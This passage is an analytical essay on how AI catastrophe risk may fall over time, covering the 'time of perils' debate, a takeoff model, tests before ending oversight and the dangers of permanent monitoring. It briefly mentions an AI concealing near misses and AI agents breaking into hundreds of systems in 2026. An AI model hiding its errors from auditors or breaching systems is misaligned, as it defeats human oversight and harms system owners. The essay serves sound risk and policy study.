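| Starts at 1 percent, halves every century | 51 percent | 76 percent | 76 percent |
| Starts at 1 percent, falls to a half after 10 years, a third after 20, a quarter after 30 and so on | 21 percent | 37 percent | certain |

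Humanity's long-term survival depends on how fast the hazard falls. In the second row the hazard never reaches zero, but humanity probably survives for ever. In the last row it approaches zero so slowly that catastrophe is still certain eventually. To keep the total risk at 10 percent, a hazard that starts at 1 percent a year must halve about every seven years, while one that starts at 0.1 percent can take 73 years to halve.

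The choice of horizon also matters. Over a century, the constant hazard of 0.1 percent is safer than the one that starts at 1 percent and halves every decade, and it becomes the worse of the two only after about 144 years. A government that looks a few decades ahead could reasonably prefer the low, steady risk, though later generations would have reason to regret that choice.

A falling hazard may also level off above zero. If it starts at 1 percent a year, halves every decade and settles at 0.001 percent a year, the cumulative chance of catastrophe is only about 14 percent after 1,000 years and passes 50 percent after about 55,000 years. Most people would probably call the dangerous period over long before then, although strictly it never ends.

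### The dispute over the "time of perils"

The claim that risk is high now but will soon become very low for good is known as the time of perils hypothesis. David Thorstad (2023), a philosopher, criticizes it in *High Risk, Low Reward*. He starts from a model in which every century carries the same risk of extinction and has the same value if people survive it. Removing all of this century's risk then adds the value of exactly one century, whether the risk is high or low, because later centuries remain as dangerous as before. The gain is much larger only if risk falls sharply and soon, as these examples of the same arithmetic show:

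| Risk per century at first | Length of the dangerous period | Risk per century afterwards | Expected future centuries | Gain from removing this century's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | for ever | – | 4 | 1 |
| 1 percent | for ever | – | 99 | 1 |
| 20 percent | 1 century | 0.1 percent | 800 | 200 |
| 20 percent | 10 centuries | 0.1 percent | 111 | 28 |

Thorstad thinks the usual reasons for expecting such a fall in risk are weak. Settling other planets would protect people from an asteroid, but it would probably happen too late to help with the dangers that worry people most, and it might not protect them from AI. Richer societies may spend more on safety, but he objects that Aschenbrenner's early economic model of this effect ties risk to consumption, whereas the dangers at issue come mainly from new technology. He also sees no good evidence that humanity will become wise enough,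 soon enough, to bring risk down to a very low level.

People who consider AI the main danger have a more specific reply. AI could cause most of the risk during one transition and then help prevent other catastrophes, so the fall in risk wouldn't depend on space travel or human wisdom. This is a good reply if the handoff to AI works, but it doesn't settle the argument, because it depends on trust surviving each generation of AI, on containing rivals and on no later invention reopening the problem.

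Another reply is that risk needn't fall suddenly. A steady decline is enough if it's fast, as in the example where the hazard halves every decade. Thorstad's challenge still applies, because someone has to explain why the decline would continue for centuries.

The dispute matters to anyone who justifies a pause by the value of a vast future. By the arithmetic in the table, a pause that halved this century's 20 percent risk would add half a century of expected future if the risk in each later century stayed at 20 percent, but 100 centuries if it fell to 0.1 percent. Someone who takes the rate-race view of the next few years can accept the figure of 100 centuries only if they assume that the race eventually ends. Someone who rejects that assumption may still want a pause for the sake of people now alive and their children.

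### When danger outlasts the takeoff period

Gan also tests versions of his model in which the danger continues after the takeoff period ends. In one, the final system's state hazard persists, and safety research at its usual share of compute reduces it by 8.3 percent a month, which halves it about every eight months. Gan scales the hazards so that the total risk at full speed is still 75 percent. By his equations, about five sixths of the cumulative hazard then comes after takeoff.

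This makes late safety work much more valuable. The table applies his value-of-a-month formula to a pause that moves compute from capability research to safety research. It shows how much the first month reduces cumulative hazard, with a minus sign where the pause adds hazard.

| When the pause starts | Danger ends with takeoff | Danger continues |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 0.255 | 0.257 |
| Month 15.1, halfway in capability | 0.140 | 0.238 |
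| Just before the end, in month 18 | −0.60 | 0.115 |

If the danger continues, people face the final system whether or not they pause, so a developer that missed the early chance to stop has much more reason to stop late.

Rules that slow development late also lower the risk more, for the same reason. Even in a milder version, where only a quarter of the hazard falls after takeoff, the lag on research models lowers the risk by 12.4 percentage points instead of 6.8, and the monthly risk cap lowers it by 19.8 instead of 10.5. The effect of compute minimums hardly changes.

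Even the continuing danger in Gan's model fades, because capability has stopped growing and safety research hasn't. In the version where the final system's full state hazard continues after takeoff, the hazard starts at about 0.10 per month and adds up to a 69 percent chance of catastrophe if nobody has done extra safety work. If capability kept growing and the hazard took three years to halve instead of eight months, that chance would be above 99 percent. If the hazard halved every four months, it would be 44 percent. So a real rate race could be considerably worse than the one Gan models, or better if AI speeds up safety research enough.

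### Tests before standing down

A long period without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the danger is over. If the annual risk is constant, it would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to be 95 percent confident that the risk is below 0.1 percent a year. The record is also biased, because nobody would be left to record an extinction. Near misses are more useful evidence. If they are 100 times as common as catastrophes, 30 years without a near miss would support the same conclusion. But that ratio would be a guess, and a capable AI system might conceal its near misses.

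To conclude that the dangerous period is over, we should see the rate of near misses fall while capability is still growing. A pause with few near misses may show only that researchers have caught up with a system that is no longer improving. The events of 2026, when agents from four companies broke into hundreds of systems, fall far short of this test.

The handoff needs its own test. A trusted AI could build a successor while a separate team plants flaws in it for independent auditors to find. If the auditors found 59 planted flaws in a row, that would give about 95 percent confidence that they catch at least 95 percent of flaws of that kind. Real flaws may be subtler, so the auditors should include people and AIs with different training, and the test should cover several large gains in capability.

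Another useful sign is the share of effort needed to keep systems aligned. If it keeps falling, safety looks more like a fixed bar than a continuing race. If rivals who care little about safety adopt the same methods because they take little effort, there is less need to police those rivals. A government should be wary of any declaration that the dangerous period is over if it depends on one company's methods and everyone else's goodwill.

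People can also withdraw in stages. Redwood Research's account allows for partial deference, in which AIs take over some tasks while people keep control of others. For example, an AI could run safety tests for a year while people repeated a sample of them. If they found errors the AI had missed, they could take the task back. This works until the systems become too capable for people to control, so developers should do most of this testing before then.

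### What permanent monitoring would need, and who would control it

Chips are the easiest thing to monitor, and *AI 2040*'s agreement depends on controlling their supply. A permanent version would need to cover new chip factories anywhere, trace chips through resale, and keep enough inspectors to respond quickly.

If dangerous systems could run on ordinary hardware, inspectors would have to watch ordinary computers and their users. Bostrom describes an extreme version, a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI flags suspicious behaviour for human officers. He presents it as an illustration and doesn't recommend it. Only AI could analyse so much data, so people would still have to decide whether to trust the AI doing the monitoring.

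The strongest objection is that such a system could entrench whoever runs it. A government that could detect a secret AI project in every home could also detect political opposition. Bostrom acknowledges this danger and warns that building such a system, even without using it, creates a risk that someone will use it. Three of the roadmap's four endings, in which the leader outruns, restrains or sabotages its rivals, could leave one company or government with enormous power. Greenblatt wants people to remain able to correct the AIs, perhaps through part of the US government, and to make the long-run decisions about values. His plan therefore depends on who those people are and who can remove them.

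Entrenchment can happen without a tyrant. In the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one commenter worries that people will tell their AI assistants to keep them faithful to a religion or ideology, and that others will copy them to prove their loyalty. Ord proposes that existential security should be followed by a "long reflection" on what kind of future is best, but this would be impossible if most people had already made themselves unable to change their minds.

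Some designs reduce the danger. The roadmap suggests monitors that inspect a data centre in detail but report only whether it is complying. Rival governments could inspect the same sites, so that no single government controlled the evidence. Monitoring powers could also expire unless legislatures renewed them. This would make abuse harder, but any renewal vote could end the system too early.

### Standing down too early or too late

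As an invented example, suppose that the risk of catastrophe without monitoring is 0.5 percent a year and halves every decade. Monitoring removes three quarters of that risk but adds a 0.1 percent chance each year of a permanent tyranny, which people consider as bad as the catastrophe. Monitoring is then worthwhile until the unmonitored risk falls to about 0.13 percent a year, which takes 19 years.

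| When monitoring stops | Added risk, compared with stopping in year 19 |
|---|---|
| At once | about 2.1 percentage points |
| Year 9 | about 0.4 points |
| Year 29 | about 0.3 points |
| Year 119 | about 8.6 points |
| Never | tyranny is certain eventually |

Stopping monitoring ten years too early or too late makes little difference here, but stopping a century too late is far worse than never monitoring at all. The advice to keep checking when in doubt depends on checking being harmless, which is roughly true of safety tests inside a company but much less true of a worldwide surveillance system. If the risk of tyranny were only 0.01 percent a year, monitoring would be worthwhile for 52 years.

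The example assumes that the hazard keeps falling. If a new invention might raise it again, it makes sense to end the intrusive parts of monitoring first and keep what would take longest to rebuild, such as trained inspectors and records of where chips are. A government that had scrapped its monitoring equipment might not have a year or two to redevelop it.
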